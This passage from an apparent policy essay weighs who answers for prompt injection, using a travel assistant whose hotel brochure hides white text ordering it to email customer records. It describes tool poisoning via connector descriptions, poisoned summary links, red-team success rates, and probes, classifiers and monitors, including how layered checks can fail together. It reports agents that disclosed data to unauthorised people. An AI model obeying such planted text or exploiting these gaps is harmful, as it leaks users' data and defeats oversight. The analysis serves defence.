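Visible text is harder to filter. Google found that most pages matching a simple search for injection phrases were research papers, blog posts and security articles about injection. A filter that blocked those phrases would delete legitimate writing. David C of the NCSC also warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

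Some instructions also have a defensible purpose. Google found site owners asking AI systems to add useful context to their summaries, and others asking not to be crawled. A contract that forbids hotels to include any "instructions to AI" would ban these too. A better contract would forbid hidden text, and any text meant to make an assistant take an action or favour one hotel over another.

A host can reasonably control who edits its files, check for text hidden from readers, and mark which parts outsiders wrote, but it can't promise that no visible sentence will ever sway a model it has never used. How much anyone can ask of a host also depends on whether it knows about the application. The hotel sends its brochure to the travel company for the assistant to read, so it can accept these duties in exchange for the listing. The owner of an unrelated website, whose page the assistant happens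 to find, hasn't agreed to any of them.

### The application developer and the deploying organisation

The argument for holding the software firm responsible is that it connected the documents to the model and the tools. Khodayari and Acharya place the "ultimate responsibility" with agent developers, who choose the model, the form in which it receives a page, the tools it can use, and how the application separates instructions from untrusted content. A hotel has no influence over these choices.

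Developers can make poor decisions about who answers for retrieved documents, as *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers studied 17 ready-made chatbot plugins that more than 10,000 websites used. Fifteen could copy text from the website for the chatbot to use, and none of those 15 separated the site's own words from its customers' words. The researchers then tested 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six displayed customer reviews, and 13 of those shops' chatbots repeated details from the reviews, so anyone able to post a review at those 13 shops could add text to the model's input.

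Seven of the plugins inserted retrieved text as system messages, the role that models are trained to prioritize most. A stranger's review therefore had the same priority as the developer's instructions. Putting retrieved text in a lower-priority role would avoid this, even while prompt injection remains unsolved.

The software firm could argue that it did not write the brochure, select the hotels or train the model, and that it can't read every file. The first three points are true, but they concern how the sentence reached the model and why the model accepted it, and the firm still decided what the assistant could do next.

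The travel company chose the hotels and profits from listing them. It is the only company in the chain that deals directly with them, and it knows which of its records would hurt customers if leaked. It could refuse partner files that anyone can edit, or give the assistant no access to the customer database.

However, a subscriber often has little ability to inspect what it bought. Only two of the 15 plugins that could copy website text showed the shop which sources the chatbot had retrieved, so most shops couldn't trace a bad answer to the review behind it. Many shops probably lacked the skills anyway. Kaya and colleagues checked 162 sites with a visible chatbot and found that 37 of the chatbots didn't work, 13 of them because the account had run out of OpenAI credit. Owners who hadn't noticed that their chatbot had stopped working were unlikely to be checking its prompts.

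It makes sense to hold the travel company responsible for the decisions it can make, which are whose documents to accept and what data to expose. If it asks the software firm for a record of retrieved sources and the firm refuses, the firm should answer for any problem the travel company could have found in that record.

### The model developer and the user

The model developer trained the model that followed the injected instruction, and no other company can change how readily the model follows such instructions. Better training also benefits every application that uses the new model, while a software firm's work protects only its own product.

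But the model developer doesn't know that a particular assistant can read customer records and send email. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the two contributions combine. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to break AI agents that had email accounts, stored files and the ability to run commands. Some agents complied with people who had no authority over them and disclosed sensitive information. Training had left the models open to such requests, and the people who set up the agents had put no restrictions on tool use. The researchers say it is unresolved who is responsible for the resulting harm.

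Under a fair division of responsibility, the model developer would make reasonable improvements and publish the weaknesses it knows about. Making it pay for every leak would hold it responsible for permissions it neither granted nor saw. Letting it disclaim all responsibility would be no better. In Security Boulevard's opinion piece *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an author whose company finds such flaws complains that AI vendors almost always replied, "It's not our problem."

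The customer who asked about parking has the strongest defense, because the question was ordinary and the customer could not see the brochure, the tools or the other people's records. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes rules for agents that act on people's accounts. Under those rules, an account holder would be responsible only for deliberate or knowing misconduct, such as giving fraudulent instructions or overriding a required warning.

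The "Summarize with AI" buttons are a less clear case. The planted words arrive as the user's own message, so a scheme that makes the customer responsible for user input would wrongly make them responsible for these words too. Microsoft advises people to check where such links lead and to treat them as cautiously as programs they download. A careful employee might do so, but it would be harsh to blame a member of the public for trusting a button that a respectable company labelled as a summary.

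People may blame users anyway. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, about a third of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one scenario, and some of that blame spread to the victim or the person using the AI. According to the study, the user usually has less money than the company that deployed the system. A company drafting terms of use should not treat an instinct to blame the customer as evidence that the customer could have done anything to prevent the harm.

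### The dispute over SQL injection

The cloud company has not come up so far, partly because Amazon, the largest cloud provider, argues that responsibility for prompt injection lies with the customer. *Prompt injection security*, a page in AWS's documentation for its Bedrock platform, calls prompt injection an "application-level security concern" and compares it to SQL injection. Amazon secures the infrastructure and the Bedrock service, and the customer must prevent injection in its own application. For the travel assistant, the customer is the software firm.

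SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose a booking site builds its query by pasting in whatever surname a visitor types. A visitor could type a surname followed by a database command, and the database would run it. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a value, never as a command.

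Amazon reasons that it can leave customers to prevent prompt injection in models, just as it sells secure databases and leaves customers to prevent SQL injection. This arrangement is fair for databases because customers have a complete fix for SQL injection and the vendor supplies the means to use it. If an attack succeeds, the customer almost certainly failed to apply the fix.

David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, and so no complete fix. He notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and that it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare. He warns that companies are now adding language models to most of their applications in the same way, but without a complete fix to adopt later.

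Amazon's own advice shows the difficulty. AWS tells customers to use parameterised queries and avoid joining strings of text. Those steps protect a database behind the assistant, but they can't separate a hotel's brochure from the instructions around it. Bedrock's own retrieval feature joins strings when it places search results into a text template. AWS also recommends checking user input, and the optional screening step it describes for agents does the same, but the customer's message about parking would pass both checks.

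Other parts of the advice are sound because they reduce the risk whether or not the analogy holds. AWS tells customers to give applications as little access as possible and to test them for injection, and it offers guardrails to detect attacks.

Amazon and the NCSC disagree less about who should act than their argument over SQL suggests. David C, like Amazon, addresses the people who design and run applications, and doesn't transfer the problem to the model's maker or the cloud company. The two organisations disagree about what those people owe. Amazon expects the software firm to prevent the vulnerability, so a successful injection looks like proof that the firm failed. On the NCSC's account, even a careful firm could suffer an injection, so the injection itself proves little, and someone has to examine what the firm did beforehand and how much it allowed the model to do.

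Rejecting the analogy also weakens Amazon's case for exempting the platform provider from responsibility entirely. A platform provider has no fix to supply, as a database vendor does, so it should at least answer for whether its guardrails work as described and for telling customers what those guardrails miss. The Coalition for Secure AI marks responsibility for retrieved text on a platform as "Shared", which could mean this if the parties wrote it down.

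### Blame when no complete fix exists

One response to the NCSC's argument is that people deserve blame only for the damage an injection causes, not for the injection itself. This response has considerable merit. David C measures the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools, and a developer can estimate that before launch without predicting what any attacker will write.

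Darapaneni and colleagues express a similar idea as a product of four factors:

Expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is the value at risk, action authority is how much the system may change without a person involved, and propagation is the number of further steps before somebody notices the failure. The three writers acknowledge that the formula is a way of thinking and not a calibrated law. They point out that an organisation can reduce the harm considerably without changing the probability, by narrowing authority and adding points at which someone can observe the system. If the travel company's database holds 50,000 customers, restricting each lookup to the customer in the conversation reduces the number of exposed records from 50,000 to one, however easy the model is to trick.

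David C describes a stricter rule, which emerged from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A hotel can't read other guests' records or send email for the travel company, so an assistant that has just read a hotel's brochure shouldn't be able to either. The rule would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop the assistant from emailing a customer the parking details it had just found, unless the software firm built a separate route for that.

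Legal writing on agents has begun to use the same approach. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that responds to criticism by publishing a personal attack without human review. The operator's liability would depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether it ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might still be primarily liable if the system lacked detailed permissions or a review step.

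Judging companies only by the damage they allowed would go too far, though. The hotel and the model developer would escape responsibility however careless they were, because they had no say over the assistant's tools. This standard would also excuse the plugin makers who gave customer reviews the same authority as system messages. They could not have prevented every injection, but they are still at fault for making injections easier without good reason. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, attacks were considerably more successful when role boundaries were broken.

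A successful injection shouldn't be enough by itself to put a party at fault. It is more reasonable to blame a party for omitting a precaution that was available, affordable and likely to reduce either the chance of an injection or the damage from one. A company that promises to stop prompt injection is an exception, because it has accepted a standard it can't meet. David C tells buyers to beware of products sold with that promise.

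### The least-cost test

This standard leaves open which precautions are affordable, and for whom. Darapaneni and colleagues apply a test from the economics of accident law, taken from Steven Shavell's 1987 work, which says that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the least cost. *Delegation Rights* uses a similar principle, favouring liability for whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk.

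To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose the travel assistant has a 5% chance each year of a leak that would cost €400,000. The expected loss is 5% of €400,000, or €20,000 a year. Three measures are available, with costs given per year.

| Measure | Who would act | Cost | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools, which cut the loss by 80% | Software firm | €6,000 | €20,000 | €4,000 | €16,000 |
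| A model improvement, which halves the remainder | Model developer | €500 per deployment | €4,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Document screening, which removes a fifth of what is left | Hotels or travel company | €30,000 | €2,000 | €1,600 | €400 |

The tool limits and the model improvement save more than they cost, so the software firm and the model developer should both act. Screening costs €30,000 and saves only €400. Even if nobody did anything else, it would save only €4,000, a fifth of the original €20,000.

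So the test doesn't always pick a single party, and stopping at the cheapest measure would be a mistake. The model improvement costs the least, but on its own it would leave an expected loss of €10,000. With both measures, the companies spend €6,500 and face an expected loss of €2,000, for a total of €8,500.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers, and the screening cost is the most doubtful. €30,000 might be realistic if people read every file. The detector that Zhang and colleagues built would cost about a dollar to run on 10,000 résumés, not counting the work of installing it and reviewing its alarms. If a check for hidden text cost less than €400 a year in total and still removed a fifth of the remaining loss, it would save more than it cost, and the travel company or the hotels should act as well.

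Screening could also cover its cost if many applications shared it. If a large booking site supplied the same documents to 75 similar assistants, one €30,000 programme would save each of them €400 and break even. Under the test, a big host therefore has to do more than a single hotel.

The same calculation applies to improving the model. The €500 price assumes that many deployments share the cost, as when 10,000 of them share an improvement that costs €5 million a year. If only 1,000 shared it, each would pay €5,000 to save €2,000, and the improvement would no longer be worthwhile for this kind of risk. It would also not be worthwhile if it mostly stopped attacks that the tool limits already made harmless.

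Whether tool limits are worthwhile depends on how likely a leak is and how the limits affect the product. If the yearly chance of a leak were 1%, the expected loss would be €4,000, so limits costing €6,000 would cost more than they could save. The model improvement would still pay for itself. The cost of limits can also include lost business as well as engineers' time, for example if customers abandoned the assistant because it couldn't email them. Once the model improvement is in place, the limits save €8,000, so they are not worthwhile if their full cost is higher.

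A further assumption is that whoever pays for a precaution also bears the loss. Suppose the leak costs the travel company and the software firm €50,000 between them, and the customers whose records leaked bear the other €350,000. The companies' expected loss is then €2,500, so they have no financial reason to spend €6,000 on the limits, although the limits would prevent €16,000 of expected harm. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude from Shavell's analysis that when several parties can each reduce the harm, a rule that spares any one of them from the loss encourages that party to do too little.

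## What model developers and application developers can each prevent

The least-cost example used invented figures for how far a better model and narrower tools would reduce the risk. AI companies and outside testers have measured some of the real effects. Their results matter for dividing responsibility, because it is unfair to hold a company to a level of protection that its safeguards don't provide.

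### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) uses a "chain of command" to give each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own rules and system messages rank highest, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that the developer or user can override. Tool results and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message have "No Authority", so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to them.

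If the software firm's program delivers the hotel's brochure as a tool result, the white sentence has no authority. But under the Spec, plain, unquoted text has the authority of the message that contains it, so if the program pastes the brochure into the developer message without marking it as a quotation or as untrusted, the white sentence counts as an instruction from the software firm. Seven of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied had roughly this flaw because they inserted retrieved text as system messages.

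A developer can also delegate authority on purpose, for example by telling the assistant to apply each hotel's cancellation rules. The model still doesn't have to follow every instruction in the hotel's file. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security steps on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The assistant should point out the steps that would weaken security and ask for confirmation before taking them.

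OpenAI states the ranking slightly differently in its research. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks tool results last instead of giving them no authority, and has the model follow a lower-priority instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the OpenAI study behind that summary, express the rule in terms of sets. The model starts with every possible response and takes the instructions in order of priority. After each one it keeps only the responses that satisfy it, unless none would be left, in which case it skips that instruction:

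B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

Here B_i is the set of responses still allowed after instruction number i, and C_i is the set that would satisfy that instruction.

If the software firm's system prompt forbids sending one customer's records to anybody else, no response can satisfy both that rule and the white sentence, so the model ignores the sentence. Without such a rule, a response could answer the parking question and also send the records, and the formula, read literally, would require the model to do both. Under the Model Spec, the model still shouldn't send the records, because tool text has no authority even when it conflicts with nothing. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend the literal reading, since it also writes in its summary that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool results. A developer can avoid depending on that interpretation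 by writing the prohibition into the system prompt.

Anthropic applies a similar standard to its Claude models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, it counts an attack as successful when the model follows an instruction that an attacker hid in content the model was processing. Both companies therefore treat obeying the white sentence as a fault in the model's behaviour, at least when the application has presented the brochure as outside material.

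### Training a model to follow the ranking

A model has to learn to apply the ranking from examples, and *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes several ways to supply them. Wallace and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 by training models to follow lower-priority instructions that were compatible with higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflicted. Later researchers built pairs of system and user messages, some compatible and some not, and trained models to prefer the better response. The 2026 paper generates its pairs from two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each instruction to produce the two responses.

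Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and makes the model more likely to produce the kind that score well. They wanted to avoid three problems: a model may fail because the task is hard rather than because it misjudged the ranking, a second model acting as judge may score responses wrongly, and a model can score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

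The researchers solved this by using very simple tasks that a short program could mark. For example, a high-priority message might tell the model never to reveal a certain PIN. During training, a separate attacker model wrote a lower-priority message to make the model break the rule, tested it and revised it based on the result, within a fixed budget. The program then checked whether the model's response contained the PIN. The researchers also included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as a request for a password labeled as not confidential in the system prompt, and counted a refusal as a failure.

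They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared it with the original.

| Measure | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of cases handled correctly, 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of injections against agents: resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test: resisted | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages: handled correctly | 86% | 86% |
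| Attacks by paid people who could revise them: successful | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of the older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The trained model scored 100% on the fixed set of injections, but people could still attack it successfully. OpenAI hired 127 remote workers to attack the models and usually offered a $510 bounty to be shared among those who succeeded at a given combination of model and task. Against the trained model, they made an average of 52 attempts per task and succeeded in 11.7% of tasks. These tasks differed from the injections in the fixed set, so the two results don't contradict each other. A perfect score mainly shows that the fixed set can no longer reveal the model's weaknesses. When Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate also started low and climbed.

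The training made the model less useful. Besides the drop in chat preferences, a separate score for response style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The harmless lookalike requests limited the loss. A version trained without them was slightly more robust, at 95.7% compared with 94.1%, but its average score for avoiding needless refusals was 0.83 instead of 0.95, and its helpfulness score was 0.61 instead of 0.77. A buyer who demanded only the lowest possible injection rate could end up with a model that refuses ordinary customers' requests.

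### How often attacks still succeed

Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show how much a model's resistance to prompt injection depends on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. It chose attacks from public competitions that had worked on many models, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. Separate coding tests covered 40 scenarios, and for these Gray Swan used automated attackers that it had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Some of the coding tests also used what Anthropic calls probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

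| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 1 | 0.1% | Not part of the test |
| Fixed attacks | 10 | 0.7% | Not part of the test |
| Fixed attacks | 15 | 1.0% | Not part of the test |
| Trained attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger trained attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |

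Anthropic believes the trained attackers have an easier task than real ones, because a criminal usually doesn't know how the target application works and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for attackers unfamiliar with the application, but weaker for those who can subscribe to it, practise in private and upload their best attack once.

The model named in a contract may not be the one that processes hostile text, which matters to anyone who chose that model for its robustness. When one of Anthropic's cyber or biology classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 handled about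 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack, while none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. These figures don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests.

Newer or larger models aren't always safer either. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released before Fable 5.1, gave way to 0.3% of attempts by the first coding attacker when it used extended reasoning, and to 19.47% by the stronger one. Without probes, both rates were much lower than Fable 5.1's. With probes, Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger attacker, with a rate of 12.80% compared with Sonnet 5's 15.76%. An application developer therefore can't rely on a model's overall reputation to choose between them.

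Scores from benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 system card reports 4.8% for the same model. Between the two publications, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed how its classifiers operated during the test. A contract that refers to a benchmark score should also identify the version and settings.

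Other developers' models did worse on the September benchmark. Attacks succeeded against the strongest of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, in 9.2% of cases after 15 attempts, and against most of the others in between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison and left out models that earlier competitions had targeted, so a buyer of another company's model should ask that company for its results. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the model's robustness in October 2026 at 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection, which are failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. Developers of applications that read outside documents need the indirect figure and the number of attempts behind it.

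A test in which no attack succeeds also doesn't rule out successful attacks in use. According to the Decoder article, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding tool in which 72 scenarios, each run ten times, produced no successful attacks. It also reports that an independent researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

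Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The newest models are probably still vulnerable to prompt injection. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, records successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and so benefits from such findings, but a single success is enough to show that an attack is possible.

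### What repetition does to a small percentage

A success rate of 1% sounds low until one asks how many chances the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

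| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In the travel example, the attack repeats without further effort from the attacker, because the white sentence stays in the brochure and the application puts it into a new prompt whenever a guest asks about parking. If 1,000 guests ask before anyone notices, a model that follows the sentence 0.1% of the time will probably leak at least once. To keep the chance of any leak across those conversations below 1%, the model would have to follow the sentence only about 0.001% of the time.

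Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula often overstates the risk to a particular target. The measured rates below come from Anthropic's tests and, for Claude Opus 4.5 (a model from late 2025), The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
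| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Fable 5.1, first coding attacker | 9.26% | 200 | More than 99.9% | 78% of scenarios |

The gaps arise because nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while attempts succeed repeatedly in others. An average of 9.26% can therefore cover applications that differ widely in how vulnerable they are. The software firm can't tell from the average whether its assistant is one of the weak ones, so it has to test its own application with its own prompts and tools.

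Clustering also makes some losses larger. An attack wording that works on the travel assistant may work on every assistant built on the same model and prompt template. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A model developer should therefore expect some attacks to succeed across all its customers even when the success rate is very low, and should plan for those successes to come in groups.

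### What an application can prevent

Suppose the assistant can open 50,000 customer records, and the model obeys the white sentence 1% of the time. Cutting this to 0.1% by improving the model would be a major achievement, but over 1,000 conversations there would still be a 63% chance of a leak that could expose all 50,000 records. If each lookup were limited to the guest in the conversation, even the original model would expose only about ten records over the same 1,000 conversations. Restricting email to the address on the guest's file would keep those ten from reaching the stranger by email.

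The code that enforces these limits should take the guest's identity from the login or booking session, since an injected instruction could change any identity the model supplies. OpenAI's Model Spec recommends recording an agent's scope as fields, including the allowed tools, a maximum cost and a stop time, so that the platform can enforce them. The travel assistant's scope might allow one booking, one email address and one hour.

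This restriction makes the assistant less helpful in unusual cases. It could no longer help a woman check her father's booking, or send an itinerary to a colleague who is travelling with the guest. The software firm can restore some of this help by adding a separate step, such as a code sent to the father's phone. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they may get used to confirming everything.

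**Separating reading from acting.** The software firm could divide the assistant into two components. One would have no tools. It would read the brochure and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the hotel's price per night and whether it has parking. The other would have the tools and would see the form but never the brochure. An instruction to email customer records doesn't fit into a field that accepts only a price, so it can't reach the component that has the tools.

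The form must be strict, because a free-form summary from the reading component could include the white sentence. But a strict form has no field for questions that nobody anticipated, such as whether a camper van fits under the entrance. The application can show the guest a free-form answer to such a question without passing it to the component that has the tools. The guest might then read something false, but the text couldn't trigger a tool call. Separation works well when the document supplies facts, and poorly when the document has to determine the next step, as with a supplier's instructions for returning goods.

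Guo and colleagues tested a weaker arrangement, in which a second copy of the model monitored whether the first followed the ranking. The paid attackers' success rate fell from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%, and their success rate per attempt fell from about 0.4% to 0.2%. The monitor also slowed the automated attacker that learned as it went. But the monitor still had to read the hostile text, so it could be fooled in ways that a component that never sees the text can't. It probably shared some of the first copy's weaknesses because both had the same training.

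The study also tested some cheaper additions, including repeating the high-priority instruction at the end of the prompt, having a second model rewrite the response, and picking the best of four responses. Some made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with only a slight loss of ability. On the model that had already learned the ranking, small gains in robustness came with larger losses of ability, and some additions reduced both. A contract that requires only "additional guardrails" could therefore leave the customer with a less capable product that is no safer. The parties should test each addition with the model they use.

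**Approval before consequential actions.** Under the Model Spec, the assistant should ask for confirmation before consequential actions when the source of an instruction is unclear, and should prefer reversible actions. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. Approval can stop an attack that has already fooled the model, but only if the approver can see what the action will do. Before an email is sent, the software firm should display the recipient and attachments directly from the tool call, since a misled model could describe the email as a parking confirmation.

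The choice of approver matters too. A guest who sees "Send details to this address?" may assume the address belongs to the hotel. An employee of the travel company wouldn't assume that, but if the assistant sends 2,000 emails a week and each check takes 30 seconds, approvals would take nearly 17 hours. If the company asked for approval only when the address wasn't on the customer's file, there might be 20 checks a week, and the employee would have a reason to look at each one.

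Anthropic's coding tool is an example of how strong the pressure to drop approval requests can be. According to Heaton, the tool's default became Auto Mode in August 2026, a setting that replaces requests for permission with an automatic safety check. Anthropic says this mode combines its probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attacker would have to defeat both independently. If the probes missed 20% of attacks and the classifier missed 10%, only 2% would get through as long as the misses were unrelated. If every attack that fooled the classifier also fooled the probes, 10% would get through. The targeted attacks Heaton describes are a reason to be cautious about assuming that the layers fail independently.

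The travel company can restrict the assistant to files from hotels under contract, and the software firm can inspect those files before the model receives them. Restricting sources limits what the assistant can tell guests. For example, it couldn't mention a street festival outside the hotel unless an approved source did. The restriction also wouldn't have stopped the white sentence, which came from an approved hotel.

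Inspection with Anthropic's probes cut the success rate of the stronger coding attacker by 77% for Fable 5.1 and 80% for Opus 5, but by only 19% for Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning. Even with probes, that attacker eventually succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against every model. Inspection therefore reduces how often an attack works, but an attacker who can keep trying will usually still succeed. Anthropic runs its probes in many of its own products, but a software firm that builds on its models shouldn't assume that the same protection covers its application. The firm should also ask how often the filter blocks harmless documents, because a hotel can lose bookings if its brochure is blocked.

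The same methods apply to text from outside tools, although checking a vendor's tool descriptions raises separate questions about who can change them. For the travel assistant, the software firm would have to build the permissions, the separation and the approval step. The travel company can provide staff to approve unusual requests, but it can't add controls that the product lacks.

### Model failure, application failure, or both

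OpenAI's rules assign authority to text according to how it arrived, which helps to identify what went wrong when a model obeys the sentence in white text.

| How the text reached the model | What the Model Spec expects | What it means if the model acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| In a tool result, with no delegated authority | Ignore the instruction | Model failure |
| As plain, unmarked text in the developer message | Treat it as the developer's instruction, within OpenAI's own rules | Application failure |
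| In a source that the developer told the model to follow | Follow it, but question suspicious steps | Application failure, and also a model failure if the step was plainly suspicious |
| In text that the user pasted without reading carefully | Ask before any costly action | Model failure if it doesn't ask |
| As false information with no instruction | The ranking doesn't decide the matter | Depends on the tools and the checks around them |

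The last row also covers documents that contain false information but no instructions. For example, a brochure could give a false address for the hotel's reservations desk, and the assistant could send a guest's booking there. Better training on the ranking wouldn't necessarily prevent this, but the travel company could prevent it by restricting the tool to addresses the company has verified.

The table shows why the model acted as it did, but not why its action caused harm. In the travel example, suppose the brochure arrived correctly labelled as a tool result. The model broke its maker's rule by following the white sentence, and the software firm's code had no limit on lookups or recipients to stop the tool calls that followed. Both the model and the application failed, and neither company's failure excuses the other's.

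The model developer could object that it never promised perfect obedience. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the models do, and says it covers the model and not the whole product, which includes other safeguards. OpenAI says its models fall short of the Spec because training may lag behind a new version, training can't cover every situation, and a model may draw the wrong lesson from it. Training may also teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, which OpenAI treats as "a serious bug".

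The software firm was entitled to rely on the published rule, up to a point. A firm that puts a brochure in a tool result has followed the maker's instructions, and the maker shouldn't later complain that it chose the wrong place. But the firm can't reasonably rely on the rule to protect 50,000 records when the maker has said that its models don't always follow it and testers keep finding successful attacks.

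The two failures also require different evidence. An engineer can check whether the application limited the lookup and test whether the limit worked. A single case of the model obeying an injected instruction is much weaker evidence against the model developer, since even a carefully trained model sometimes fails. Stronger evidence would be that the model failed far more often than its published results suggested, or that the developer knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it. Whether such a failure is also a legal defect depends on the law that applies.

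Fallback models complicate this division. If the software firm tested its assistant with Fable 5.1 but Opus 4.8 answered the guest who asked about parking, the firm may have learned little from its tests about the model that leaked the records. The firm can't train either model or control Anthropic's classifiers. It can set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that the weaker model will sometimes answer, provided the model developer has told it when this happens and how well that model resists injection.

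## Deciding who answers for third-party tools and connectors

The software firm can limit what the travel assistant does with the email connector. But the connector's vendor also supplies text to the model and can change that text without asking anyone.

### How a connector adds text twice

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the connector is called a server, and the part of the application that connects to it is called a client. The client first requests a list of the server's tools, and the application normally passes their descriptions to the model. Text from the vendor therefore enters the prompt before the assistant does anything, and again with the result of every tool call.

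A tool's description can do harm even if nobody uses the tool. According to Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), a malicious server can change the model's behaviour before any call takes place, so requiring users to approve each call comes too late. The server doesn't need a link to the other tools, because it can instruct the model to use them. For example, a weather tool's description could make the assistant copy every outgoing email to another address, even if no guest ever asked about the weather.

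The software firm may read a tool's description on the day it connects the tool and never see a later version. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, states that a server's set of tools "MAY change over time". A server that supports change notices should send one when its list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again. The client may then give the new text to the model without showing it to anyone. The page doesn't make clear whether rewording an existing tool's description counts as a change to the list.

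The list may also depend on the credentials the client presents, so a review using the software firm's test account could miss a tool available only to the travel company's account.

Results are harder to review in advance, because every call produces a new one. A tool that returns "Message sent" today could return a paragraph of instructions tomorrow, and the protocol has no way to announce the change. Error messages are easy to overlook. Clients should pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its request, so a vendor could return an error asking for the guest's full booking history.

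A vendor can narrow this route by publishing an output schema, which fixes the fields and value types in a result. The schema has the same strengths and limits as the strict form that separates reading from acting. The protocol makes it optional.

### Malicious tools and honest ones

Tool poisoning means putting malicious instructions in a tool's description. Willison pointed out in April 2025 that the model can see these instructions but the application doesn't normally display them to users. A vendor that poisons its own tool is plainly at fault, but that vendor may be as hard to find as the author of the white sentence. The software firm would then have to answer for choosing that vendor.

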